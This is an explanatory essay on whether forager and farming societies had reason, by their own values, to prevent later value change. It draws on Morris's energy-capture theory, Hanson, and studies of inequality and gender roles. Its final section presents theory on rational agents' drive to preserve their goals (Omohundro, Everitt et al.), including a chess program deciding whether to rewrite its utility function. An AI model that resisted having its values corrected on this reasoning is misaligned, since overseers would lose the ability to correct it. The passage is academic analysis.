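# Could a forager or farming society rationally have prevented later value change, judged by its own values?

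## What does it mean to judge later value change by a society's own values?

For most of their history, humans lived by hunting and gathering. Farming and herding began to replace that life about 10,000 years ago, and over the last few centuries industry has replaced farming as the way most people make a living. As the way people made a living changed, so did their moral views, including how much authority a leader should have, what one owes a neighbor, and whether one person may own another. This history raises the question of whether people living before such a shift had good reason, by their own values, to stop it, and whether they could have.

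The *own-values test* means judging a later state of the world by the values of the society that preceded it. Suppose a traveler takes a band of thirty foragers to stay for a week in a farming village, where they see granaries full of barley, a chief who takes a share of every harvest, and slaves who grind the grain. The traveler tells them that their distant descendants will live this way and asks whether they would prevent it if they could. To apply the test, the foragers must judge the village by their own standards, not by the villagers' or ours. The example compresses a long history, since in many regions people farmed for thousands of years before they had chiefs or slaves, and the first people to plant seeds did not foresee all of this. The same test can be applied to English farmers of 1700 looking at a factory city.

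### The three eras

In the *forager era*, which lasted until about 10,000 years ago, most people lived in wandering bands of roughly 20 to 50. These bands commonly enforced norms against bragging, openly dominating others and hoarding large game. In the *farmer era*, most people lived in village communities of roughly 500 to 2,000, where people owned land, herds and often slaves. Empires rose and fell but had rather little effect on daily life. In the *industrial era*, which began only a few centuries ago, most people have come to live in metropolitan regions of roughly 100,000 to 10 million.

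Growth rates also differed greatly between the eras. By a rough estimate, the forager population doubled every 250,000 years and the farmer population every thousand, while industrial output doubles about every fifteen years. Farmers, unlike factory workers, could expect their grandchildren's world to look much like their own. The era names describe only how most people lived. Foragers continued to live beside farmers for millennia, and some still do.

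### Ends, means and beliefs

Something has *final value*, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) define it in *A Distinction in Value*, if it is valuable as an end and not merely as a means to something else. What people want only as a means has *instrumental value*. They also distinguish final value from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. For example, a band may cherish a valley for its own sake because their dead lie there. The valley then has final value for the band, but not intrinsic value, because its value depends on its history rather than on its soil or game.

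A hunter who kills a large animal may share the meat because it rots and someone else may have the luck next week. He may also think it contemptible to eat while others go hungry, however much food is stored. Grain keeps, so a farmer with a full granary has less need to share as insurance. If foragers cared only about insurance, they would have no complaint against a locked granary, because it insures them better than sharing did. They would see it as a loss if they despised stinginess in itself. An archaeologist cannot tell from the granary which of these the foragers cared about.

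Changed beliefs can also look like changed values. *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels 1999) opens with the Persian king Darius, who knew that the Callatians ate the bodies of their dead fathers while the Greeks burned theirs. Both customs may have expressed the same duty to honor a dead father. Rachels held that many apparent moral disagreements are about facts. In his example of eating cows, given in the lecture notes *Rachels, Ch 2*, someone who believes that human souls return in cattle can share every value of a neighbor who eats beef and still find the meal horrifying.

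People disagree about how much of the historical change was only in instrumental values. The game designer Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that instrumental values change a lot while core values, such as experiencing happiness, have not changed that much. The economist Robin Hanson answered that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with people today. He added that people mostly do not know which of their own goals are fundamental. His second point is the bigger problem for the own-values test, because it means that asking the foragers would not be enough to establish what they fundamentally valued.

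A value can be useful to a society even if the people who hold it don't think of it as a means to anything. If the historian Ian Morris is right that each era's way of capturing energy shapes its values, then obedience to chiefs may have spread because it suited farming, but it does not follow that farmers obeyed to get better harvests. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrased, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that ancient people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and would stop once they saw no practical point in it. Hanson replied that most people's attitudes to marriage, children, war and death are not functional "in their own heads". He seems right, since a father does not care for his daughter as a means to anything, even though natural selection may have favored caring fathers.

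Some shifts do reach final values. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* distinguishes three kinds: people may add or remove goods from their list, widen or narrow the circle of beings who count, or rank the same goods and beings differently. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel 2022) reviews the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, on which only the ranking can change because all human beings share the same ten basic values. If Schwartz is right, none of the village's values would be wholly alien to the foragers, but they would find them ranked in an unfamiliar order, with obedience, say, far above independence.

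### Value change, value drift and the three verdicts

*Value change* is any lasting shift in what a society's members hold to be good or right, whatever its cause and whether or not it is an improvement. *Value drift* is value change that the earlier holders did not choose and would not approve of. If a band argues for several winters about whether to feed strangers and decides that it should, its values have changed without drifting. If its descendants come to admire a chief for the number of his slaves, though nobody along the way chose that change and the old band would have condemned it, their values have drifted. Usage varies, and *A Model of Value Drift*, which summarizes a master's thesis in economics, counts both growth in wisdom and the erosion of values that people hold dear as drift.

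Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a set of notes on a talk by Hanson, helps explain why the term "value drift" sounds alarming. In ordinary decision theory, an agent revises its beliefs as it learns, while its values stay fixed and are the basis for every decision. But on the narrow definition, nobody can call the coming of farming value drift before working out what foragers would have said about it, and they might have given several different answers depending on when they were asked.

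The *immediate verdict* is what earlier people would say on first seeing the later world. A forager who watches a grown man kneel to a chief may say that these people have no self-respect, and want to go home. The *informed verdict* is what they would say after learning the facts. They hear that the granary feeds the village through winters that would kill some of the band's children, but also that villagers work longer hours and fall sick more often. The *reflective verdict* is what they would say after also thinking through their own values. A woman in the band might notice that she dislikes the chief because she thinks nobody should live at another's command, and then wonder what that implies about how some of the band's men treat their wives.

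Mowshowitz covered all three when he imagined an average ancient Greek or Egyptian in today's world. He predicted that the visitor would feel a temporary shock, then approve of the longer lives and better houses, and on reflection endorse the end of slavery. He may be wrong, but the shock alone doesn't contradict him, because he predicted it.

Philosophers who tie value to desire make similar distinctions. Some start from people's actual desires, and others from what people would desire if fully informed. Others, as van de Poel explains, start from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette but wish that he didn't. Judgments based on more idealized desires carry more authority but are harder to establish. Someone has to decide which conditions are ideal for judging, and van de Poel notes that this decision itself involves value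 judgments. A modern writer trying to work out what a forager would value under such conditions can easily substitute his own values.

### Why the earlier society's values

Most of the change that led to the present looks good by present values, because that change produced those values. A slaveholding Roman could have approved of the change from foraging to Roman society for the same reason. Since people would approve of almost any outcome they lived in, their approval doesn't show whether their predecessors had reason to resist it. Their predecessors need not share that approval, and Danaher thinks it quite likely that people today hold moral beliefs that their ancestors would find abhorrent.

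What it was rational for a forager to do depended on what foragers wanted and knew. The own-values test concerns those reasons and leaves open whether the change was for the better. Someone who believes in moral truths that hold for every era can say that abolition was progress and also that a slaveholding society had a reason, given its own values, to prevent it. Van de Poel suggests that if values are beliefs about what is good, new information or experience can justify people in changing them. This idea narrows the gap between what a society had reason to do and what was better. Village life might have taught farmers something about the good that no forager could have known, but it might equally have made them less aware of something foragers knew well.

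One could object that the people who will live with a change deserve a say in it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a similar view about individuals in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the blog Open for Debate. He argues that a person deciding whether to adopt a child should give weight to the values he would have as a parent as well as to his present ones. Earlier societies may not have needed this principle. Foragers who wanted their descendants to be content with their lives already had a reason, based on their own values, to care what descendants who lived in villages thought of village life.

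### Whose values?

So far this section has treated a society as having one set of values, but the members of every society disagree. A chief and his slave will judge a future without slavery differently, and a husband and wife may disagree about a future in which she can leave him. Danaher writes that the majority in most societies long accepted the inferior standing of slaves and women as received moral wisdom, but that some people may always have contested it. He cites a passage in the *Politics* where Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature.

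A society's values may differ from those its members privately hold, so counting how many members hold each value does not solve the problem. Van de Poel explains this difference using an account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. If everyone in a group believes that the others follow a norm and think it right to do so, each member expects punishment for breaking it and follows it, even if they all dislike it. Where the subject is taboo, they may never learn that others dislike it too. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where the practice was widespread even though surveys found low support for it. People asked about such a norm in front of their whole village might therefore give a different answer than they would in private.

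Defining a society's values as whatever its customs and leaders uphold makes sense for predicting what the society would have *done*, since those with power would have made the decision. But using that definition to judge what the society had good reason to do is close to circular. If ranking masters above slaves is one of the society's values, then the slaves' opinion of slavery hardly counts by that society's standards, so anyone who uses the definition accepts the ranking before examining it.

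No formula removes this difficulty, but it helps to say each time whose verdict is meant. Masters and slaves, husbands and wives may well have agreed that neglecting the dead is wicked, so we can speak fairly safely of the society's verdict on that, but not on slavery, marriage or obedience. The problem is harder for farming societies, because their ranks stood further apart and men near the top wrote most of the surviving texts. But even the members of a forager band of thirty disagree. A young hunter may judge life in a settled village quite differently from a grandmother who can no longer keep up on the march.

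### Four separate questions

Hanson and the researcher Ben Garfinkel both made the historical comparison prominent while writing about AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that people who had really understood what changes were coming would probably have voted against most of them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel pointed out that no one decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that hierarchies would grow stricter.

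Hanson's claim is about what people would have wanted, and Garfinkel's is about what anyone could choose. Either could be true without the other, so it helps to split the larger question into four. Would the earlier society's members have disapproved of the later world, and on which verdict? Could they have foreseen it? Could they have stopped it? Would stopping it have been worth what they had to give up, by their own values?

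A band might hate the idea of village life without realizing that its own habit of gathering wild barley led there. It might foresee village life, because a village already stood across the river, but have too few people to stop it from spreading. Or it might be able to stop its own young people from planting, but then lose more children after each bad winter than it could bear. A good case for prevention needs a favorable answer to all four questions, though some answers can be less certain than others. A band that thought village life was only a possibility could still have had reason to take a small precaution, such as shaming anyone who kept a private store of grain.

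## How much did values change from foraging to farming to industry?

Foragers and farmers seem to have disagreed about much more than details, so foragers may have had reason to fear what their descendants would value. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) argued that people's values depend mainly on how they get their energy, and that most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century approved of inequalities that most people now condemn.

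Morris opened the book with an evening in 1982, on his first excavation in Greece. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. People in Birmingham, where Morris came from, would have called the man selfish, but in the village the arrangement was so ordinary that the question seemed simpleminded. Morris wondered whether the man was teasing them, though his wife was still the one carrying the sack. He came to think that the old man held the values of farmers, while he himself held those of people who live on coal, oil and gas.

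### Morris's theory

A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to stay alive. Morris's measure in *Foragers, Farmers and Fossil Fuels*, energy capture, also counts fuel and the plants and animals that people use for clothing, shelter and work. Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day for the most successful foraging societies and a peak of about 30,000 for farming societies. Western industrial societies averaged more than 230,000 by the 1970s. Neather's newspaper review of the book puts foragers between 4,000 and 8,000.

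These estimates are rough. The geoscientist Earl Cook published similar ones in 1971 without giving his sources. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) describes trying to improve on Cook's estimates with archaeology, written records and ethnography covering the last sixteen thousand years, and ending up with similar numbers. The farmer era includes both hamlets of gardeners and imperial Rome, and many farmers lived far below the peak.

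Morris then rated how far people in each era accepted political hierarchy, unequal wealth, male dominance and violence. In words, the ratings come to roughly this:

| | Forager era | Farmer era | Industrial era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Unequal wealth | Rejected | Accepted | Partly accepted |
| Male dominance | Partly accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
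| Violence | Accepted in some situations | Less accepted, except from rulers | Rejected |

The !Kung San, foragers of the Kalahari, mocked, bluntly criticized, ostracized and in extreme cases exiled anyone who tried to give orders. Among foragers, each tool usually belonged to someone, but they considered refusing to share as bad as setting oneself above others. Men usually took the lead, although a wife could leave an abusive husband without much fuss. Foragers also accepted revenge killings and raids on rival groups. Morris estimates that at least 10 percent of adults died violently.

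Farmers cared a great deal about rank. They justified it with reasoning Morris calls the Old Deal, which held that the king guarded his people as a shepherd guards a flock, and that his wealth was both a result and a sign of the gods' love. Rebels commonly complained that their king had broken the bargain, and wanted a better king. Because land passed from parents to children, men policed their daughters' virginity and their wives' fidelity to be sure who their heirs were. Forced labor was almost unknown among foragers, but few farming societies did without slavery or serfdom. In classical Athens as many as one person in three was a slave.

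In the industrial era, much of this reversed within about two centuries. Most governments now at least profess that everyone is equal before the law. People tolerate unequal wealth more than foragers did, and tend to want equal opportunity and some redistribution rather than equal incomes. Danaher concludes that farmers' values are more alien to ours than foragers' values are. Attitudes to violence did not reverse, since by Morris's account people became less tolerant of it at both transitions.

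Morris meant these as ideal types, simplified models that leave out much local variation. He chose the four topics partly because they interested him, and wrote that critics could test the theory by comparing other values. His choice affects how large the change looks. Someone who compared attitudes to grief, hospitality or infant care might have found less change.

Values changed because more energy allowed larger and denser populations, which needed new ways of organizing themselves. People experimented, and societies whose values suited the new conditions outgrew their neighbors, conquered them, or were imitated. Writers call this process *cultural selection*. In the podcast interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris 2022), Morris explains how it produced forced labor. A landowner has more fields than he can work himself, but farming yields too little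 surplus to attract free workers with wages. He threatens to break poor people's legs unless they work for him, and they agree. Societies organized from the top down won out over others, and their writers came to describe the arrangement as right.

The same steps can also lead toward equality. In the nineteenth century, Britons noticed that their country was doing well, and some credited its parliament. They proposed giving the newly rich a say in government, and then even more people. By the end of the century, people who defended slavery were starting to seem like cranks. In both cases, a society's values could change without anyone setting out to change them.

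Several reviewers found this mechanism less convincing than the pattern. Peter (2015), in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepted that values and energy are connected but found no clear account of how. He replied to Morris's slogan that each age gets the thought it needs by saying that farming also brought widespread malnutrition, which nobody would say farmers needed. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, objected that if extra farm workers added little to the harvest, landowners should have wanted fewer of them. He thought that farming did not require slavery, which was basically a relation of power.

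Ranalli also pointed out that selection can explain why some values spread, but not where they came from. He suggested that two drives recur in every era, one to dominate others and one to resist domination, and that conditions favor one or the other. If he is right, foragers would have recognized the drive to dominate in a farming village's chief, because they had spent their lives resisting men like him.

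### Hanson's variant

Hanson agrees that farming changed values a great deal, but he explains the industrial era differently. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he argued that farming required people to do things that felt unnatural, and that religion, honor and politeness helped make them do it. In his view, these pressures work best on the poor, so they weakened as industry made people richer, and attitudes drifted back toward those of foragers. He made an exception for attitudes that help industry create wealth, such as putting up with being ranked and ordered about at school and work.

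Morris and Hanson therefore explain the table's last column differently. Morris argues that political equality spread because it made industrial societies more productive. Hanson thinks people moved back toward equality because they had become rich enough to do so, whether or not it helped their societies. He suspects that it now harms them.

Hanson tried a test in *Staying Like Foragers*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. He asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each change as a move toward forager style, a move toward farmer style, or hard to classify. Averaged over the models, the share of classifiable changes that went toward forager style was:

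- 37 percent for 1400 to 1726
- 59 percent for 1726 to 1826
- 65 percent for 1826 to 1926
- 89 percent for 1926 to 2026

The trend fits Hanson's theory, including the movement in the opposite direction before industry. But the models both chose and scored the changes, and they learned about foragers from modern writers, who may make foragers sound more like modern people than they were. The changes a language model lists as notable are also not a random sample of what changed. The test therefore shows that Hanson's categories match a common modern account of Western history, which is weaker evidence than a match with the history itself.

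Changing attitudes to violence fit Hanson's account badly. He expected richer people to become less warlike and less cruel, and counted this as a return to forager ways. But if Morris is right that foragers accepted revenge and raiding, people who reject violence are moving further from foragers. The same goes for marriage and work, where many people now want more equality between men and women than foragers practiced.

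### Quantitative tests

The psychologists Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared values across economies long before Morris did. In *Relation of Child Training to Subsistence Economy* (1959), they used ethnographers' reports on 104 societies, most without writing, to rate how hard adults pressed children to be obedient and responsible or self-reliant and independent. They expected more pressure toward obedience and responsibility where people stored food, because a herder who neglects the routine may lose months of food, while a hunter who tries something new risks only a day's catch.

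They then compared societies that accumulated a lot of food, in herds or stores, with societies that hunted or fished as needed. Of the 23 societies that leaned most toward compliance, 20 accumulated a lot of food, while 19 of the 23 that leaned most toward self-assertion accumulated little. This is unusually good evidence about values because people tend to teach their children what they think is good. But Barry, Child and Bacon compared societies from roughly the same period, not ancestors with their descendants, and neighboring societies may resemble each other because they share a history.

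*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), by Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, looks at differences among farmers. It tests the economist Ester Boserup's argument that the plough made farming men's work because it takes more upper-body strength than a hoe and is harder to combine with watching children. The paper links records of how some 1,200 ethnic groups traditionally farmed to the places where their descendants live now. In countries where people's ancestors used the plough, women's participation in the labor force was roughly 15 percentage points lower than in countries where they did not, and people were more likely to agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce.

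The link might run the other way, if societies that already kept women at home adopted the plough more readily. To check, the three economists used climate and soil, which affect what crops a society can grow but don't depend on its views of women. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. The result held, including among the children of immigrants to Europe and the United States, who live under the same laws and in the same labor markets but whose ancestors farmed differently.

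*Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (2009), by Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues, estimates how much of an advantage in wealth passes from parents to children in 21 populations. It counts material wealth such as land and livestock, bodily wealth such as strength and hunting skill, and relational wealth such as allies. If one forager's parents were 10 percent richer than another forager's, he would on average be about 1.9 percent richer. The figure was about 3.6 percent among farmers and 4.3 percent among herders.

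They also calculated Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The average was 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farmers, as in Danaher's summary of Morris. People who gardened with hand tools averaged 0.27, about the same as foragers. This suggests that heritable land and animals produced much more inequality than planting crops did by itself.

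Archaeologists have since found the same delay in the remains of houses. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Timothy Kohler and colleagues compared the floor areas of more than 47,000 dwellings at over 1,100 sites, spanning more than ten thousand years. Lasting inequality in house size typically appeared more than a millennium after people began to cultivate plants. It arose where land, not labor, limited the harvest and where settlements formed hierarchies, with large ones ranked above smaller ones. Villages outside these hierarchies stayed fairly equal long after people had domesticated plants and animals. In a companion paper, *Assessing Grand Narratives of Economic Inequality across Time*, Gary Feinman and colleagues found so much variation between regions that they rejected the idea of a single path from equality to inequality. They attributed part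 of the variation to how people governed themselves.

Houses and inheritances show who had what, but they are only indirect evidence of what people approved of. The family in the smallest house may have thought the largest one a disgrace. In his summary, Danaher counts a group as valuing something if its members lean toward it in their behavior, punish people who deviate, and express approval. Floor plans are evidence of at most the first of these. The study of child training comes closer to measuring the other two.

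### Athens, slaveholding foragers and other exceptions

Morris's book includes replies from critics, two of whom thought his averages hid too much. According to Pitetti's (2017) review in *Ecozon@*, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the classicist Richard Seaford cited classical Athens, where male citizens governed themselves as equals, as a farming society that contradicts the model and is too important to set aside. The historian Jonathan Spence found Morris's picture of the world bland, with little sense of what living in any of these societies was like.

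Morris replied that all scholarship simplifies, and that the only question is how much simplification a given problem requires. That is a fair answer if the problem is to explain why farming societies on different continents resembled one another. It is less convincing for the own-values test, because how a forager would judge a village depends on the kind of detail that Spence found lacking. For example, a rating of "accepted" for hierarchy doesn't distinguish a peasant who loves his king from one who has never thought about the matter.

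Athens is only a partial exception. Its citizens rejected kings, but they owned slaves and excluded women from politics. Morris treats Athens as a trading city that drew extra energy from abroad and so anticipated industrial values. Ranalli thought trade itself was a better explanation, because merchants need room for initiative and laws that hold officials to account, however much energy they use. On either explanation, people in the farmer era could value political equality, at least among themselves.

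Seaford also objected, on more political grounds, that Morris made the ideas of today's ruling class look like laws of nature by assuming that competition and efficiency drive every culture's development. Morris dismissed the charge, saying that people in every period simply learn from experience. Pitetti thought this reply showed a fondness for reductive reasoning. He noted that Morris equated common sense with embracing markets and wage labor, which does look like the assumption Seaford had criticized.

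In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow challenged the view that foragers lived in small bands of equals by collecting cases of foragers who did not. At Poverty Point in Louisiana, foragers built enormous earthworks more than three thousand years ago. On the Great Plains, some peoples gave a police force the power to punish only during the yearly buffalo hunt. Fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest had nobles and kept slaves, while their neighbors in northern California, also foragers, mostly refused to keep slaves.

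Morris concedes that the pattern holds for most foragers, not all. Nobles and rich burials tend to appear where wild food was plentiful enough for people to settle and store it, roughly as he would predict. In a second interview, with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he described the graves at Sungir, northeast of Moscow. About 32,000 years ago, people there buried their dead in clothes sewn with thousands of beads, along with mammoth tusks that had taken hundreds of hours to straighten. If the graves dated from 2000 BC, he said, everyone would take them for those of a powerful chief and his family. He called such cases very rare, but a real challenge for evolutionary theories of history.

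Graeber and Wengrow also called attempts to measure ancient incomes and inequality, Morris's in particular, "a bit silly". Morris replied in his 2022 paper on prosperity that specific figures will always be debatable, but that the general rise in energy is clear. He is right about energy, but the objection is stronger against the ratings of values, because values have no unit comparable to the kilocalorie.

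The contrast between California and the Northwest is the hardest case for him. Both peoples lived well on wild food, but they disagreed about whether one person may own another. Abundance may have made slavery possible for foragers, but whether they adopted it depended on something else, perhaps a deliberate refusal to live like their neighbors. So "forager values" is a reasonable label for what most recent mobile foragers believed, but it may not fit everyone who lived before farming. The foragers whom ethnographers studied had also traded and fought with farmers for centuries, and many lived on land that farmers did not want.

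The scheme leaves out herders. Ranalli describes their values as toughness, loyalty, honor and often belligerence, and notes that they repeatedly conquered and ruled farmers in places including Mesopotamia, India and Persia. A farming society could therefore contain two moralities, with a warrior class that favored hierarchy and violence much more than the farmers did.

### Did only instrumental values change?

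Katja Grace suggested that core values such as happiness have hardly changed, but Hanson disputed this. If Grace is right, farmers ultimately wanted the same things as foragers, and foragers who wanted to prevent farming could have objected only to how farmers pursued them.

Grace's view has some support. Morris, who stresses change more than most, lists a few concerns that researchers find everywhere, among them fairness, justice, love, preventing harm and holding some things sacred. He attributes them to biology, which has changed little since farming began. Ranalli adds security and autonomy. He thinks foragers often had a fair amount of both, while farmers gave up autonomy to secure the harvest and a lord's protection. Even people who praised hard work liked comfort. In eighteenth-century Europe, peasants remembered the fifteenth century, when the Black Death had left fewer workers and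 higher wages, as a golden age of leisure, cakes and ale.

Hanson's own theory also gives her view more support than his reply does. If attitudes return to forager style once people are rich enough, then some forager inclinations must have survived ten thousand years of farming. He himself calls forager habits more natural to our DNA than farmer ones. But an inclination is not the same as a value, since a farmer who felt a natural urge to defy his father might have thought it sinful.

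Fairness is a good test of how much a shared core of values settles. Wiblin and Harris quote Morris as saying that foragers took fairness to mean treating everybody the same, while farmers took it to mean respecting people's differences. Egyptians thought it fair to treat Pharaoh unlike anyone else because they believed he was a god. A forager who came to believe this might kneel to him too, so Grace could say that the two groups shared a value and disagreed about a fact, like Rachels's neighbors who disagree about eating cows.

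That explanation does not extend very far. The old man on the donkey had no belief about his wife that implied the sack was less of a burden for her. They may both have thought that a husband's comfort mattered more than his wife's, which is a difference in whose interests matter. Aristotle, as Morris paraphrases him, held that some people fulfill their nature only by working under another's orders. This sounds like a factual claim, but few people would have found it plausible unless they already ranked masters above slaves.

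The best evidence that people valued putting men first for more than its usefulness comes from the children of immigrants in the study by Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn. Even in families that no longer ploughed, the preference lasted in cities, across borders and into the next generation. If their ancestors had held it only because it made ploughing efficient, it should have faded. Habit and inherited beliefs about what women can do may explain part of this, but people who keep to a rule after it stops being useful are probably not treating it only as a means.

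Neither Grace nor Hanson has much direct evidence on happiness, since no one surveyed people at the time. The peasants who missed their cakes and ale certainly liked being happy, but they may not have thought that happiness made a life good or could excuse disobeying a father or a priest. Overall, the evidence suggests that people in all three eras shared a core of concerns but differed in how they ranked them and whose interests they counted. A forager could share the farmer's love of his children and sense of fairness and still be appalled by how the farmer lived.

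### The best-evidenced changes in each transition

Of the value changes between foraging and farming, the growing regard for obedience and rank has the most support, because different kinds of evidence agree on it: the ratings of child training, most ethnographies of mobile foragers, and most surviving texts from farming societies. Small male elites wrote those texts, but anthropologists who lived among peasants in the twentieth century regularly found villagers who took pride in knowing their place, which partly makes up for the texts' narrow authorship.

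Tighter control of women is well documented for farmers who ploughed and much less so for those who used hoes. The rise in inherited wealth is as well measured as anything in prehistory, but historians have to infer that people approved of it. Slavery became far more common, but it was not confined to farmers and, if Ranalli is right, not all farming societies practiced it. The evidence on violence is weakest, because a fractured skull can show how someone died but is little evidence of whether his neighbors thought the killing was justified. If unequal houses usually appeared a thousand years or more after the first crops, many generations of early farmers may have kept values that their foraging ancestors would have recognized.

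The shift from farming to industry is documented in laws, newspapers, petitions and, eventually, opinion polls. Slavery went from being seen as ordinary to being seen as indefensible in about two centuries, and hereditary rule lost most of its defenders. In one worldwide poll, 81 percent of people called equality between men and women important. The figure was 98 percent in Britain, 78 percent in Iran and 60 percent in India. Attitudes to unequal wealth have changed less and vary more between countries.

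It is still uncertain how much of the change in values during the industrial era was caused by industry. Ranalli argues that the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment came before the factories and helped to bring them about. If so, some people began to change their values while they still lived by farming.

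## Does a rational agent have reason to stop its values from changing?

Most foragers would probably have objected to the inherited rank and slavery that later became ordinary among farmers. But people can object to how others think without having a reason to act. A general argument about rational choice provides that reason. People act on their values, so descendants who care about different things will also make a different world.

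### The value-preservation argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent ranks possible futures by its present values. Decision theorists represent these values with a *utility function*, which gives each future a score.
2. Whoever acts later, whether the agent's older self or its descendants, will choose by the values they hold then.
3. Successors with other values will often choose futures that score lower by the agent's present values. Given the same options, they can never do better by those values than successors who share them.
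4. Other things equal, the agent therefore has reason to prefer successors who share its values.

Let U be the agent's present utility function and X the set of options its successors will have. A successor who shares U picks the option x in X that scores highest under U. A successor with other values picks some option y from X, and U(x) ≥ U(y) for any y in X.

An agent can have reason to stop its values from changing even if it is unselfish or its values are bad. A band that wants everyone fed has the same reason to worry about stingy descendants as a tyrant has to worry about a kind heir. But the argument assumes "other things equal", meaning that the successors will have the same options, knowledge and skill whichever values they hold. If new values come with something else the agent wants, it has to weigh that benefit against the change in values.

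Suppose a society gives each future three points per unit of rites performed for its ancestors and one point per unit of wealth. If it keeps its values, its descendants will have 10 units of each. If its values change, its descendants will abandon the rites and care only about wealth, but they may get more of it.

| Future | Rites | Wealth | Score by old values | Score by new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
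| Values kept | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Values change, modest wealth | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Values change, great wealth | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

By its own values, the society should reject a change that brings 25 units of wealth, accept one that brings 60, and be indifferent at 40. If it doesn't know which of the first two amounts will follow, and wants the highest expected score, it should accept the change when the chance of getting 60 is above 3 in 7, or about 43 percent. So the value-preservation argument doesn't give a society reason to reject every change in values, even if it cares about its rites three times as much as its wealth. The descendants would approve of either change because they would score the old life at only 10, so their approval doesn't show whether their ancestors should accept it.

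Even a society that accepts the change for 60 units of wealth would rather have both the wealth and the rites, for a score of 90. It accepts its descendants' new values only because they come with wealth, so it should first look for a way to get rich without changing its values.

The example assumes that enough wealth can make up for any loss of rites. Some people would refuse to trade rites for any amount of wealth, as they would refuse to sell a child, and they would have reason to reject both changes. The scores also leave out the burdens of prevention and whether the society cares less about distant generations, either of which could change the answer in a close case.

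### Three kinds of agent

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals. Bill Hibbard proved a version of this claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents the argument applies to. Their agents are idealized computer programs that can replace their own utility functions while they act on the world. They distinguish three kinds:

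- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present utility function, and correctly predicts that a changed self will act differently.

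At time t, a realistic agent maximizes the expected value of

u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_t+1) + γ² u_t(h_t+2) + …

where u_t is its present utility function, h_k is the history of the world up to time k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later moments count for less. A hedonistic agent replaces u_t in each term with the function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses the same sum as a realistic one but mispredicts the histories.

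Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that earns points for playing chess well. The program discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that gives everything the highest score. A hedonistic program makes the change, after which winning makes no difference to its score. An ignorant program is indifferent to the change, so it might make it by accident. A realistic program doesn't make the change, because it predicts that it would then play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself. Hibbard had proved only that leaving itself unchanged is one of an agent's optimal policies.

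A band that judged the future only by how satisfied its descendants would be would resemble the hedonistic agent. It could succeed by raising children who were content to go hungry, which few parents would want. Foragers who planted barley and assumed their grandchildren would still live by the band's rules would resemble the ignorant agent. They would care about the right things by their own standards but do nothing to protect them.

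In their proof, Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's success by its original utility function, and they call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by that measure. Their theorem shows what follows if an agent judges the future by its present values, but it gives no reason to judge the future that way.

They also assume that an agent can combine any action with any utility function, and that the world never responds to a change in the agent's values. The agent can therefore get anything with its old values that it could get with new ones. Under these assumptions, the society in the example could have its 60 units of wealth and keep its rites too. Foragers may not have had that choice. If a village could guard its granaries only by teaching children to respect private property, it could not store grain and keep its old values.

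### Parfit's Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He then asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to, because the man who begs will be only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask her to revoke it, and Parfit thought she might plausibly feel bound to refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married.

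The young man's plan ensures that the peasants will get the land even if his values change. A society could do something similar by giving fields to a shrine and forbidding the priests to sell them. The rites could then continue even if its descendants lost their faith. A society that cares about outcomes has reason to protect them from changes in its descendants' values, and preventing those changes is only one way to do so. The endowment will not be enough, however, if the society also wants the rites performed sincerely.

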